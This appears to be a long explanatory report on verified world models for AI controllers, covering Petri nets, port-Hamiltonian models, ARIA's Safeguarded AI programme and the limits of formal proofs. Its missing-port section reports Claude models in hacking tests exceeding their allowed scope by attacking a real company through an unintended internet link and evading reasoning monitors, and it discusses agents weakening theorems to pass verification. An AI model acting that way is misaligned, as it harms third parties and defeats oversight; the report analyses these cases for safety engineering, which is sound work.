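The German aerospace centre DLR applied passivity to whole robot arms. The arms' joints flex slightly, so the motor and the arm do not move exactly together. In 2007, Alin Albu-Schäffer, Christian Ott and Gerd Hirzinger showed that feedback from torque sensors can make each motor behave as if it had less inertia, which keeps the controlled arm passive. They tested the controllers on DLR's lightweight robots. The proofs establish that contact is stable, but they do not limit how hard the robot may press on someone's hand.

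Engineers have used port-Hamiltonian models to prove stability in power networks, with proofs like van der Schaft's. These proofs have the limits described earlier, and they also do not cover a grid's digital protection equipment.

### Petri nets in factories, offices and homes

Engineers have used Petri nets to design factory control rules that cannot deadlock. Suppose one job occupies a drill and waits for a lathe, while another occupies the lathe and waits for the drill. In the Petri net, this happens when a group of places runs out of tokens and no later firing can refill it. In 1995, Joaquín Ezpeleta, José Manuel Colom and Javier Martínez showed how to find such groups in a broad class of manufacturing systems and add a place that limits how many jobs may enter. Their method builds the proof into the design, because the added place rules out the deadlock.

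Office procedures such as insurance claims can also get stuck. In 2009, Dirk Fahland and colleagues checked 735 business processes from banking, telecommunications and other industries for deadlocks and for steps that could wrongly start twice. Each check took a few milliseconds. One of their three methods divides a process into fragments with a single entrance and a single exit, then checks the fragments separately. Such narrow interfaces are ideal for compositional checking. The checks cover the order of the steps, but not whether the decision on a claim is correct.

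Bang & Olufsen's BeoLink system, which carries sound and video between rooms, is a case of verification closer to hardware. Its devices use a locking protocol so that only one of them controls a shared service at a time. Researchers at Aarhus University worked with the company's engineers to model this protocol as a timed coloured Petri net and check it by exhaustive search. The model's clock always advances, so the system never returns to exactly the same state. In 2001, Søren Christensen, Lars Kristensen and Thomas Mailund solved this problem by merging states that differ only in absolute time, which left a finite number to check. Their proof covers the protocol in the configurations they searched, but does not include continuous physics or bound the probability of failure.

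### Rebuilding epidemic models

The categorical tools are much newer and have been tested mainly in epidemiology. AlgebraicPetri, a package for the Julia programming language, implements the gluing of open Petri nets described earlier. In 2020, Micah Halter and Evan Patterson used it to rebuild COEXIST, a British model of COVID-19, from a net for one population and nets for infection between populations.

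The benefit is easiest to see in the earlier SIR model. With ten age groups, its three places become 30. Anyone may infect anyone else, so there are 10 × 10 = 100 infection transitions, plus ten for recovery. A modeller who writes the equations by hand can easily make a mistake, and has to edit the equations for every group to add a hospital stage. With AlgebraicPetri, the modeller changes the disease net once and combines it again with a net that describes the age groups. The combined model is as large as the handwritten one, so simulating it takes just as much computation.

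Many public-health modellers prefer stock-and-flow diagrams, in which a stock is a number of people and a flow may depend on any of the stocks. In 2022, John Baez, Xiaoyan Li and colleagues released StockFlow, a software package for joining these diagrams. They used it to combine three parts, covering the course of the disease, vaccination and infection without symptoms, into a simplified version of a COVID-19 model used in Canada.

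These projects are simulations. The software ensures that the parts fit together as the wiring diagram specifies, but an epidemiologist still has to estimate the infection rates and compare the forecasts with data. Engineering applications were less developed. Bakirtzis (2022), in *AlgebraicSystems*, called the advances "predominantly theoretical" and proposed software that would relate models of requirements, behaviour and architecture. It would warn users when a composition failed, without requiring them to know category theory.

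### Why not use Modelica?

Modelica, a popular language for joining physical models, dates from 1997. Car makers, energy companies and others use it for design and simulation. Its components contain equations without fixed inputs and outputs, and engineers join them at connectors. Two joined electrical connectors follow the same rule as a 0-junction in a bond graph. Modelica also handles events such as a valve opening, so it can describe a wider range of systems than a basic port-Hamiltonian model can.

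Modelica does not enforce an energy balance. Its standard mechanical connectors pair force with position rather than velocity, so their product is not power. A component can also contain any equation, including one that creates energy. A Modelica model can be passive, but someone has to prove it separately.

ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024) gives the programme's negative verdict on both Modelica and DTDL, Microsoft's language for describing digital twins, in a single sentence. Modelica's features make the verdict easy to understand. Once an engineer has fixed the parameters, inputs and starting values, a model normally describes a single course of events. It can draw random numbers, but each simulation produces only one sample. The language has no standard way to state that a breakdown rate lies between two values and that a specification must hold for every rate in that range,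 or to attach a certificate about a neural controller.

Modelica also struggles with systems whose connections change during a run, because its tools normally fix the equations before the run starts. Participants in ARIA's discussion mentioned port-Hamiltonian systems whose connections change when a switch operates, but this was not one of their main topics. They hoped the new language would do for modelling what relational algebra did for databases after 1970.

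Existing Modelica models can still be useful. Other programs can run them many times with different parameters, or analyse their equations outside the language. An engineer who has a tested Modelica model of a pump has good reason to translate it rather than start again, as long as the translation preserves the properties the proof depends on.

### The missing combination

The proofs in these cases are about stable contact, stable voltages or the order of events. NLR's models combine physics, chance and human decisions, but their results are statistical estimates. None of these projects proved a bound on the probability of an accident in a model of that breadth, and none of the controllers was a neural network. A verified world model for an AI controller would need the breadth of NLR's models and the kind of proof that engineers have so far obtained only for much narrower systems.

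## What has the Safeguarded AI programme built?

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to produce that missing combination. It runs from mid-2024 to late 2027 and has so far produced modelling software, several demonstration models and a large body of theory. As of autumn 2026, ARIA had not reported an AI controller with a certificate against an SDCPN, and it had moved the focus of its applied work from physical systems to computer security.

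### From a forum post to a programme

In December 2022 David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, published *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* on the forum LessWrong. The post proposed using AI systems close to human level to build a detailed simulation of the world, then training a stronger AI and proving that it avoided catastrophe in the simulation. Some readers doubted that anyone could make such a simulation accurate enough, or that the method could make even one robot factory provably safe. In March 2024 Dalrymple added a note that the new thesis for ARIA had largely superseded the post.

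Under the ARIA thesis, engineers would need a model of only the system the AI was to control, such as a power grid. General-purpose AI would help write the model and design a controller, and a "gatekeeper" would let the controller run only if it came with a valid proof. In the 2026 revision of Dalrymple's thesis, Nora Ammann, who helped run the programme from the start, recalls that it also had a political aim, which was to use working examples to build a consensus that powerful AI should affect the world only through gatekeepers.

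The programme had three parts, and ARIA has since changed all of them.

| Part | Original job | Decision in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Create languages for models and proofs, and software for using them | Widen the work and add £18 million |
| Machine learning | Train AI systems to use the tools | Cancel |
| Applications | Build controllers for physical systems | Finish the existing projects, then concentrate on computer security |

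### The bet on one language

After a workshop in Birmingham in March 2024, ARIA wrote that much of the programme's value would come from a single expressive language for describing real-world dynamics, goals, safety properties and neural controllers. A proof has to connect all four. If a power grid model and its safety specification were written in different languages, someone would have to show that "overload" meant the same thing in both.

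Dalrymple and Ammann compare this language to the relational model of databases, which Edgar Codd published in 1970. Before then, a program usually had to follow the links in the computer's stored data, so reorganising the storage could break the program. Codd represented data as tables and defined a small set of operations on them. A user could ask which customers had fewer than 15 units of nitrogen left, and the database would work out how to find them. Similarly, a team would describe a tank once, and any tool for simulation, proof or control could use the description.

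The comparison makes the project look better than it should, because a relational query on finite tables always finishes, while no algorithm can settle every reachability question about SDCPNs. Joining one Petri net to another can also give it new behaviour, whereas joining a table of customers to a table of orders doesn't change what either table means.

In Ammann's version of the plan, the common language sits beneath the familiar ones. Engineers could still write Petri nets, differential equations or Markov processes, and the common language would define how they combine. It would allow infinite state spaces and represent both known probabilities and ignorance expressed as a set of distributions. Specifications could also compare outcomes with those of doing nothing. If a storm had a 3 per cent chance of blacking out a town whatever the controller did, no controller could meet a limit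 of 1 per cent. An engineer could instead require that the controller add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the risk.

### Two cancellations

In June 2025, DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) listed the £18 million machine-learning award, which was to go to a single team. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, Dalrymple explains why the agency stopped the award. For a year, every new frontier model had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and tests by the non-profit METR showed the same trend. General-purpose models seemed likely to learn many of the necessary skills without a dedicated team. Close to the application deadline, Dalrymple told colleagues that the programme would more likely than not select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

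ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, for a different reason. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA explains on the programme's page that this depended on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which has since proved false. If anyone can rent a powerful model, a gatekeeper on the power grid still protects it from a bad controller but doesn't stop someone else from using the same model to attack the grid.

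The first round funded nine teams across the UK, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA let the teams' projects run to their planned end and considered extending a few.

Ammann became programme director in spring 2026, succeeding Dalrymple, who had held the post for almost three years and stayed on as technical adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover as normal for an agency that appoints directors for fixed terms. Ammann's thesis followed in May, with the £18 million reassigned to tooling, and cybersecurity chosen as the initial focus for applications.

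### How many theory teams remain?

In Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (20 November 2025), John Baez, whose work on open Petri nets the programme draws on, described a further change, writing while some 60 people from the programme were meeting in Edinburgh. Many teams of category theorists had been designing formalisms, which David Jaz Myers was supposed to integrate. According to Baez, Dalrymple had recently cut all but a few of these teams off from the main project, leaving them free to "do whatever they want".

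Baez listed three remaining parts. Amar Hadzihasanovic, Owen Lynch and two others would probably build a "categorical core", software for programming with category theory concepts. Myers would continue with DOTS. Other teams would build example applications, including Jade Master's work on coloured Petri nets.

ARIA's *Funded projects* gives a less drastic account. Of the first 18 theory projects it lists, 11 are active and seven are closed. The active ones include Alessandro Abate's work on certifying AI agents and Mirco Giacobbe's on supermartingale certificates. The two accounts can both be true, because a team can keep its grant without contributing to the shared toolkit. A team may also stay in the programme after its project closes. ARIA marks Master's original project as closed, but Master reports on Manifund that the current team has moved on to the programme's third phase.

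When the programme's director changed in 2026, ARIA also said that the theory teams' contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same. This doesn't contradict Baez's report, which was about 2025. Baez was not part of the programme and apologised for any errors, but he had spoken to several people who were. If his report is right, the programme now has less to integrate, which improves the chance of a usable toolkit by 2027, though the common language may cover fewer kinds of system than Dalrymple first hoped.

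### Petrinaut and its models

The most visible product is Petrinaut, a free, open-source program for drawing and simulating Petri nets in a web browser. It comes from HASH, a software company that also leads the programme's research on how people and AI systems work together on models. A user draws the places and transitions, then adds data types, equations and firing rates. An AI assistant helps experts describe their own systems and understand other people's models.

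ARIA published three groups of Petrinaut models in September 2026. The last gas-supply model is an SDCPN in which the supplier's own plant breaks down about every 90 hours. This is more often than in reality, so that users can see the effect. Each breakdown lasts 24 hours, during which tankers come from a more distant plant and take almost twice as long. Customers use gas at a constant rate, so the model can't show a shortage caused by a surge in demand.

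In the truck model, an operator runs eight trucks on motorway, urban and mountain routes. Brakes wear 2.5 times as fast on mountain descents. A planned service takes five hours and makes the truck as good as new, while repairing a roadside breakdown takes 12 hours and restores the truck only partly. Services and repairs share the same two bays, so when late servicing leads to breakdowns, the repairs take up bay time needed for overdue services.

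The truck model also shows how easily a rule can change when it is translated into a formal language. A guard stops a truck from leaving once its running hours exceed nine. If the guard checks only the hours already driven, as ARIA's description suggests, a truck that has run for eight hours can still set out on a 420-kilometre motorway trip and finish with about 13 hours driven. ARIA also describes nine hours as the European limit on continuous driving, but it is the normal daily limit, and drivers must take a break after four and a half hours. Proving that every truck satisfies the guard would therefore not show that the fleet complies with the law.

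The semiconductor model has 16 machine chambers, three types of chip and up to 50 batches in progress. Breakdowns become exponentially more frequent with wear. A machine fails about seven times as often as a new one at a wear level of 0.85, the default level for maintenance, and eight times as often at 0.9. Maintenance takes a chamber out of use, but postponing it risks more defects.

Each batch in this model has to stay together, whereas a real factory can split a batch and rework part of it. ARIA concedes that this makes the model's output too low, but argues that comparisons between scenarios remain valid because they all share the simplification. That doesn't follow, because splitting batches reduces the losses from contamination, so a factory that can do it may be right to postpone maintenance even when postponing gives worse results in the model.

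The decisions that ARIA describes in these models follow fixed rules, such as a reorder level or a wear threshold, not the output of a neural network. Certifying an AI controller would require adding the controller and a formal specification, then proving a bound on the probability of failure. Proving such a bound for SDCPNs remains an open problem.

Composition is also unfinished. ARIA describes Petrinaut as able to use existing models hierarchically, but the programme's code repository lists designs for joining nets and comparing their versions as in progress, and designs for abstracting nets as planned. The theorems that would show that guarantees still hold when nets are joined are also still to come.

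HASH has made the most progress with industry. Its team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built a library of models of their processes. In a May 2026 post on the programme, HASH's chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, describes pilots with chemical and pharmaceutical firms and asks for partners in other industries. Vilkinsons adds that HASH is still investing in machine-learned world models, although the programme has stepped back from them.

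### A database that checks proofs

The programme is also designing a shared store for models, specifications and proofs. Ammann wants the store to save a change only after checking an accompanying proof that the stored guarantees still hold.

The 54-unit nitrogen tank shows why this would help. Its supplier reorders at 15 units, with at most two loads of 12 on order. If one engineer raises the reorder level to 25, liquid and loads on order can total at most 25 + 24 = 49 units after an order, so the tank never fills up. If another engineer keeps the level at 15 but allows three loads, the maximum is 15 + 36 = 51. Each change is safe alone, but combining them allows 25 + 36 = 61, and the tank can fill up and vent gas. Ordinary version control may merge the two edits without a warning because they affect different lines. The proposed database would reject the merge and identify the guarantee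 it breaks.

The research lab Ink & Switch is building much of this infrastructure. Its *Introducing GAIOS* describes a shared platform on which the programme's teams can connect their modelling and simulation tools, with version control and access permissions. The lab is also working on Geolog, a system for data that several people can edit and audit. In an application for working capital on Manifund, Ink & Switch writes that, given the programme's goals and timetable, "failure to achieve all of them is the likely outcome".

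Other tools have a less certain place in the final product. CatColab, from the Topos Institute, is a web-based tool for building formal models collaboratively, with a choice of several kinds of diagram. Ammann lists it in the thesis's further reading, among works that motivate or extend the programme's thinking, rather than among its deliverables. The programme's mathematicians also have alifib, a proof assistant like Lean.

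A 300-page text on DOTS and the rest of the system was supposed to bring the theory together. Baez reported that Myers, Sophie Libkind, Matteo Capucci, Jason Brown and others were due to finish it by September 2026. It is unclear whether they did. ARIA's programme page doesn't mention the text, and Master's update from about October describes the teams' combined final output as still to come.

### HACMS, the precedent for cybersecurity

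The turn to cybersecurity draws on HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017 to build vehicle software that attackers could not take over. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026.

One of its main components was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Its developers had proved that the code meets its specification. In a test on a helicopter, expert attackers who started with control of the camera software could not reach the flight controls, because the only way out of the camera's part of the computer was through the verified code.

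The effort required explains why few others have followed. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann says that verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years, and the effort has historically grown faster than the size of the system. Ammann is betting that AI can reduce that effort. In a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, general-purpose models wrote verified code for 82 per cent of tasks in one proof language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third. In 2026 a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original data.

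ARIA has given £22 million to eight projects that apply this approach to working software and hardware. Their targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Each team works in eight-week cycles, and independent attackers test the results of each cycle. Innovate UK Business Connect advertised a further deadline in October 2026, with £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team. Before the call, Dalrymple's leading idea was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems now use the internet to send data that once went through dedicated wires.

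HACMS is good evidence that verified software can resist skilled attackers, but much weaker evidence for verified world models. The specification of zlib is one sentence about files, and seL4's proof concerns memory and permissions, which engineers define themselves. The helicopter's proofs did not require a model of wind or a worn rotor. Even the firewall would protect a power grid without a model of how the grid behaves.

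### A sensible response or a retreat?

The case for cancelling the machine-learning award is strong. The money would have paid one team to develop skills that the leading AI companies were already developing on a far larger scale. If general-purpose models can write the proofs, the £18 million does more good spent on better tools for checking those proofs. Cybersecurity is also urgent because the same models help attackers. A red team can show within weeks whether verified software withstands attack, whereas a chemical plant might run for years before anyone learned how good its safety case was.

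Faster AI is a weaker reason for dropping the second round of physical projects. An AI that writes proofs quickly still needs a model of the plant, a way to bound rare failures in an SDCPN, and data on how often the pumps break. Those were the hardest problems in the original plan, and computer security avoids most of them. ARIA's reason was that a demonstration would have less political value because gatekeepers could no longer keep dangerous AI away from the public, but a certified controller would still be just as useful to a grid operator.

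Physical systems are still part of ARIA's plans. Ammann's thesis keeps energy, transport and medical devices as later targets, and the agency was still describing SDCPNs as an investment in September 2026. But the people working on physical systems are now mainly HASH, Master's team and the remaining theorists, and they have about a year left. Ammann has left open whether to hold another call for applications in 2027. Any team it funded would have only months to build a model, prove something about it and test it on a real plant before the programme ended.

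## How could anyone know that the model matches the world?

A team that proved a safety bound for a chemical plant would still have to show that the plant behaves like the model. Another proof can't show this, because a proof only derives what follows from definitions, and whether a real pump fits those definitions is an empirical question. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on evidence about AI agents, points out that a proof is meaningful only if the system in use corresponds to its formal description. Engineers have to establish that correspondence by measurement, and their measurements cover only a finite number of past cases.

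### The objection

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody can show that the model matches the world for the dangers that matter most. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally verified part of the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proof covered the computer's logic, but not the parachute, the Martian atmosphere or a faulty transistor, any of which could have ended the mission.

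Dalrymple and colleagues hope to go much further, for example by building a machine that makes DNA to order, with a proof that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Such a proof would need a model of what any DNA sequence can do in a human body. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares this kind of demand to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what much of our RNA does, and the model would also have to include quantum chemistry, which Hatfield-Dodds calls "wildly past the state of the art".

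Even with a complete set of physical laws, a prediction needs a starting state. In 2024, Google scientists and their colleagues mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. A chemical plant is far simpler, but nobody knows the thickness of every pipe wall in it. Two pumps of the same design differ after a year of wear, so a proof about the design may not hold for the pump that is running.

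These doubts can easily outweigh the proof:

P(harm) ≤ ε + P(the model is wrong in a way that matters)

Suppose ε is one in a million and there is a one in a hundred chance that the model leaves out something important. The bound is then about one in a hundred.

The objection is much stronger for biology than for machines designed to be predictable. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours formally verified software, though not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. Keles (2026) is also optimistic, and writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that AI has made formal verification mainstream within a year. But Keles adds that the label "formally verified" does not inspire much confidence, since such systems can still have bugs. Testing has the same weakness, though less visibly, as with the driverless car's million safe miles.

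### Allowing more than the world can do

One reply is to use a conservative model, which allows everything the real system can do and perhaps more. The earlier motor shows what this costs. Its rotor starts at 4 rad/s and its net energy supply never exceeds 5 J, so a rotor with inertia M satisfies ½Mω² ≤ ½M × 4² + 5. Dividing by ½M gives

ω² ≤ 16 + 10/M

The right side grows as the inertia M shrinks, so the smallest possible inertia is the worst case, and a proof for it covers all larger values. The limit was 6 rad/s for an inertia of 0.5 kg m² and about 7 rad/s for 0.3. If an engineer knows only that the inertia is at least 0.01, the limit rises to about 32 rad/s, which is probably too high to be useful.

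Widening the range works well when the engineer knows which quantity is uncertain. It doesn't help with a quantity that isn't in the model, because there is no range to widen. For example, if a bolt works loose and half the rotor flies off, a wider range for the shaft's speed doesn't account for the danger.

Human actions are harder to cover. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the possible ones, but the list could miss something, such as a technician propping a valve open with a spanner. If the modeller instead allowed anyone to open any valve at any time, the model would include this action, but no controller could keep the modelled plant safe.

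### Using a range of probabilities

The same idea applies to probabilities, so data can set the range of breakdown rates that a proof about lorries has to cover. Suppose a fleet has made 600 trips with three breakdowns. The standard 95 per cent interval for the breakdown rate runs from about 0.1 to 1.5 per cent. The method puts the upper end too low at most one time in 40. Reducing that to one in a million, as a safety case might require, raises the upper end only to about 3.5 per cent. If the controller can tolerate that rate, the engineer can remove nearly all the statistical doubt by using this wider range.

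However, the calculation assumes that future trips will resemble the 600 past ones. If the fleet made all of those trips in summer, the data contain little information about icy roads, and changing the confidence level doesn't correct for that. Someone who understands lorries has to decide whether to widen the range for winter.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* describes a related method, safe policy improvement. The method keeps every model consistent with the data so far, and replaces a controller only if the new one is provably better in all of them. It currently requires a lot of data and doesn't scale to general state spaces. The paper proposes extending it to agents that learn as they work, but reports no experiments.

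The paper's example is a delivery robot in a warehouse. After training mostly in the main corridor, the robot finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, because the model has no data on the forklifts there. The paper proposes that the verifier mark the shortcut as uncertified. That would work for places the robot has rarely visited, but it would help less if forklifts began to use the main corridor, where the robot's plentiful data would all be out of date.

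### Monitors and backup controllers

A third reply is to have a backup in case the model is wrong. A monitor compares the model's predictions with sensor readings. If they disagree, or if the system comes too close to a limit, a simple backup controller takes over. ARIA's 2026 thesis lists both correctness and fail-safety as goals for physical control systems.

For the motor, the backup could be a brake. Suppose the monitor reads the speed every 0.1 seconds, the brake takes another 0.2 seconds to grip, and nothing can accelerate the shaft by more than 5 rad/s². Before the brake grips, the shaft can gain at most 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 rad/s. To keep it below 6 rad/s, the monitor has to act at 4.5 rad/s:

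trigger speed + greatest acceleration × total delay ≤ speed limit

This guarantee depends on the speed sensor, the brake and the figure for the greatest acceleration, not on the controller or the energy supply. Together they make a much smaller model that is easier to test, but it is still a model. If a jammed gear could accelerate the shaft at 10 rad/s², the monitor would have to act at 3 rad/s, and a motor that normally turns at 4 rad/s could never run.

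*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, found that runtime monitoring was the most mature approach and the only one with demonstrated use in production. However, the guarantees from monitoring cover only one step or a short period. In one study the survey describes, of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most of the unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safely completed task. A physical controller could have the same problem. If a monitor keeps blocking attempts to vent a tank because gas would reach the workers below, the tank stays at high pressure.

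A backup also needs a safe state it can reach. A motor can be stopped safely, but an aircraft in flight or a hospital's power supply can't.

Monitors are poor at detecting errors in small probabilities. Suppose a model puts the rate of a dangerous failure at one in a million per hour, but the true rate is a hundred times higher. There is still a 42 per cent chance that a full year passes without a failure, which would leave the error undetected. If a failure did occur, the accident would be the first evidence that the model was wrong.

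### The missing port

Open-systems models can also fail through a missing port, a connection that a real part has but the diagram lacks. This failure is specific to these models because they define a part as interacting with other systems only through its interface, and all the composition theorems rely on that definition. Assume-guarantee reasoning, for example, checks every input that a part declares, but no others. If a port is missing, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the plant.

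Suppose a belt missing from the model connects the motor to another machine and delivers 3 J to the shaft. The stored energy can then reach 12 J instead of 9 J, and the speed can reach 6.9 rad/s instead of 6. The models of the coil, the rotor and the gyrator are all correct, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time will find no mistake.

Missing ports are also hard to find because there are so many pairs of parts to check. A plant with 30 parts has 435 pairs, and one with 1,000 parts has 499,500. A wiring diagram implies that two parts with no wire between them do not affect each other directly. Engineers usually draw the wires they know about and don't examine the other pairs, so most of these claims have no evidence behind them.

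Conservation laws can help reveal errors in a model of a physical system. If meters show 20 W entering the motor, the model predicts losses of 10 W and the stored energy is constant, then either the predicted losses are wrong or 10 W is leaving through a port that nobody declared. A nitrogen leak would appear as a gap between the tank's gauge reading and the level expected from deliveries, draws and boil-off. But a signal can carry almost no power, so an energy check would not reveal an extra network cable.

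An open network connection of this kind caused four incidents that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, assessed in September 2026. In each case, the company was testing a Claude model's hacking ability by having it break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve hidden information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did. In July, Anthropic had attributed this to a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests. As is standard for such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that the released versions have, but this makes sense only if the network is closed.

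In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database. A proof that no attack could leave the practice network would have been correct for the network Anthropic thought it was using.

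These incidents also show how long a missing port can go unnoticed. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, which dated from January 2026 and became known only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

Missing ports are more dangerous when the controller is a capable AI, because an AI that is trying to finish a task may try every route it can find, including undeclared connections. These runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems from the practice network and the company's name matched the fictional target's. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and tended to dismiss evidence that the internet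 was real. It also believes that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the isolation had worked.

Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents from its first report. New monitors that block actions in real time caught them reliably. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning described everything as simulated. A monitor is generally more trustworthy if its evidence doesn't come from the system it watches. For example, a monitor on the network cable can check for traffic to public addresses without relying on the model's account of where it is.

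### Who would write the models?

A large world model could contain thousands of parts, and the experts who understand them have limited time. They could write only the specification. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) presents a system called FORGE, in which a language model writes code in a restricted form of Java and separate tools verify it against an engineer's specification. Developers of safety-critical software have long divided the work this way. But the approach saves less effort in world modelling, where most of the work is describing what the plant does, and no verifier can check that description against a specification.

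AI can produce proofs in large quantities. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, with an average of almost 1.5 million lines of proof per library. The proofs concern compiled code, the instructions that a processor runs. This code is already an exact formal object, so nobody had to estimate its behaviour from measurements. A nitrogen tank has no such code, and the rate at which its insulation ages has to be measured.

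Translating a description in words into a formal model is harder for AI than proving things about the model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that language models' translations from ordinary to formal language are usually correct in form but often wrong in meaning. If the intended rule is "order when the tank is below 15 units" and the translation has "above" instead, a tool that checks only the form will still accept it.

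*AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) studied this problem in scientific software, using the proof checker Lean. Lean's error messages helped AI agents fix their syntax and find the right theorems, and access to relevant libraries helped them finish individual proofs. The largest improvement came when experts specified in advance what each quantity represented, which assumptions were allowed and how the detailed and simplified versions had to correspond. Without these instructions, agents could silently change the meaning of the problem, add unsound assumptions or weaken the theorem. Lean accepts a weaker theorem as long as its proof is valid. The study concluded that agents work well on individual proofs once someone has fixed the formal structure, but are unreliable at designing that structure.

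*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* proposes giving the language model feedback from the world as well. When a robot enters unfamiliar surroundings, the language model would write a small world model in the language of PRISM, the probabilistic checker mentioned earlier. A verifier would check the world model against the specification, and the language model would revise it. The robot would then act, collect new data and repeat the process. The new data are essential because the verifier checks only whether the robot is safe in the model, not whether the model matches the world. Without them, the language model might get its world model through verification by removing real hazards, such as forklifts.

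### Learning the parts from data

Engineers can learn the equations for each part from measurements instead of writing them by hand. Neary and Topcu (2022) tried this with simulated springs, masses and dampers in *Compositional Learning of Dynamical System Models Using Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks*. Their neural networks learn the functions in the port-Hamiltonian equations, such as the stored energy H and the losses R, while the matrix J for each part is known in advance. The network produces a matrix L and sets R = LLᵀ, which guarantees zᵀRz ≥ 0 for every z. The energy inequality therefore holds in the learned model throughout training.

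Neary and Topcu trained one network for each of two parts, using 100 simulated runs per part. They joined the networks in the usual way, by adding the energies and inserting the known connection. The joined model accurately predicted how the two parts moved together, although it had no training data from the joined system. They also joined copies of the two networks into a chain of ten parts with an oscillating force at one end. Without further training, the model correctly predicted how waves of energy travelled along the chain.

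In another test, they treated the connection between the two parts as unknown and learned it from only four observations of the joined system, each covering a single time step. Each part has two variables, the stretch of its spring and the momentum of its mass, so the connection is a 2 × 2 block with four unknown numbers. So few observations can be enough because each one gives four equations, one for each variable in the joined system, for a total of 16. An engineer could use the extra equations to look for missing ports. If a hidden spring tied one of the masses to a wall, no choice of the four numbers would satisfy all 16 equations.

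They also proved a bound on the error of the joined model. Let εᵢ be the largest error in the rate of change of part i, ηⱼ the largest error in the energy gradient of part j, and σᵢⱼ the strength of the connection between them. If the connections are known, the error in the joined system's rate of change is at most

Σᵢ εᵢ + 2 Σᵢ Σⱼ₍ⱼ>ᵢ₎ σᵢⱼηⱼ

For a chain of ten parts with nine connections of strength 1 and every ε and η equal to 0.01, the bound is 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28. It grows only linearly with the length of the chain.

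This result falls short of a safety guarantee for three reasons. The bound applies to the rate of change at one instant, and small errors in the rate can add up to a large error in the predicted position. The bound also requires the largest error over a whole region of states, whereas the experiments measured average error on 20 test runs. Finally, the bound assumes that the real system consists of exactly the declared parts and connections, so a missing port invalidates it.

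The built-in energy inequality is not evidence of accuracy either, because a network trained on data from the wrong motor would also satisfy it. The experiments used simulated data, and the simulated system had the port-Hamiltonian form by design. Real machines also have connections that impose algebraic constraints, like the two capacitors that had to share a voltage, and the explicit equations in these networks cannot include such constraints. *Neural Port-Hamiltonian Differential Algebraic Equations for Compositional Learning of Electrical Networks* (2024) extends the approach to systems that have them.

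### Are modular models easier to audit?

Modular models are easier to review because each expert can read the part they understand, and a part that appears many times needs reading only once. The air-traffic model for eight aircraft joined 323 Petri nets of only 43 kinds. But reuse also copies any mistake into every aircraft, so each of those 43 kinds deserves more scrutiny than a net that appears once.

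But dividing a model among experts may leave nobody responsible for the gaps between the parts. For example, if a pump expert models the pump and an electrician models the power supply, heat from the supply may reach the pump through a wall that appears in neither model.

The Lean study offers some indirect evidence that explicit interfaces help, since the experts' statements of what each quantity meant improved correctness more than better tools did. But it measured how well AI agents wrote formal statements, not how well people found mistakes in them. A direct test would give reviewers two versions of the same plant model, one built as a single large model and the other as a set of connected parts, with the same errors inserted in both, and count how many they found. The errors should include missing ports, because a test that used only wrong numbers would favour the modular version.

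Reviewers can look for missing ports by experiment instead of by reading. They can disconnect everything that the diagram shows as connected, disturb one part and see whether any other part responds. In a chemical plant, this could require an expensive shutdown, and the experiment would still miss a connection that appears only at high temperature. For a practice network, reviewers only need to try to reach a public website from inside before the test begins.

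## How do these formalisms compare with other kinds of world model?

Instead of modeling a system with ports and wires, an engineer could write a probabilistic program, build a hybrid automaton, or use a neural network that simulates the world. A missing connection can make any of these models inaccurate, including one built from ports and wires.

### Probabilistic programs

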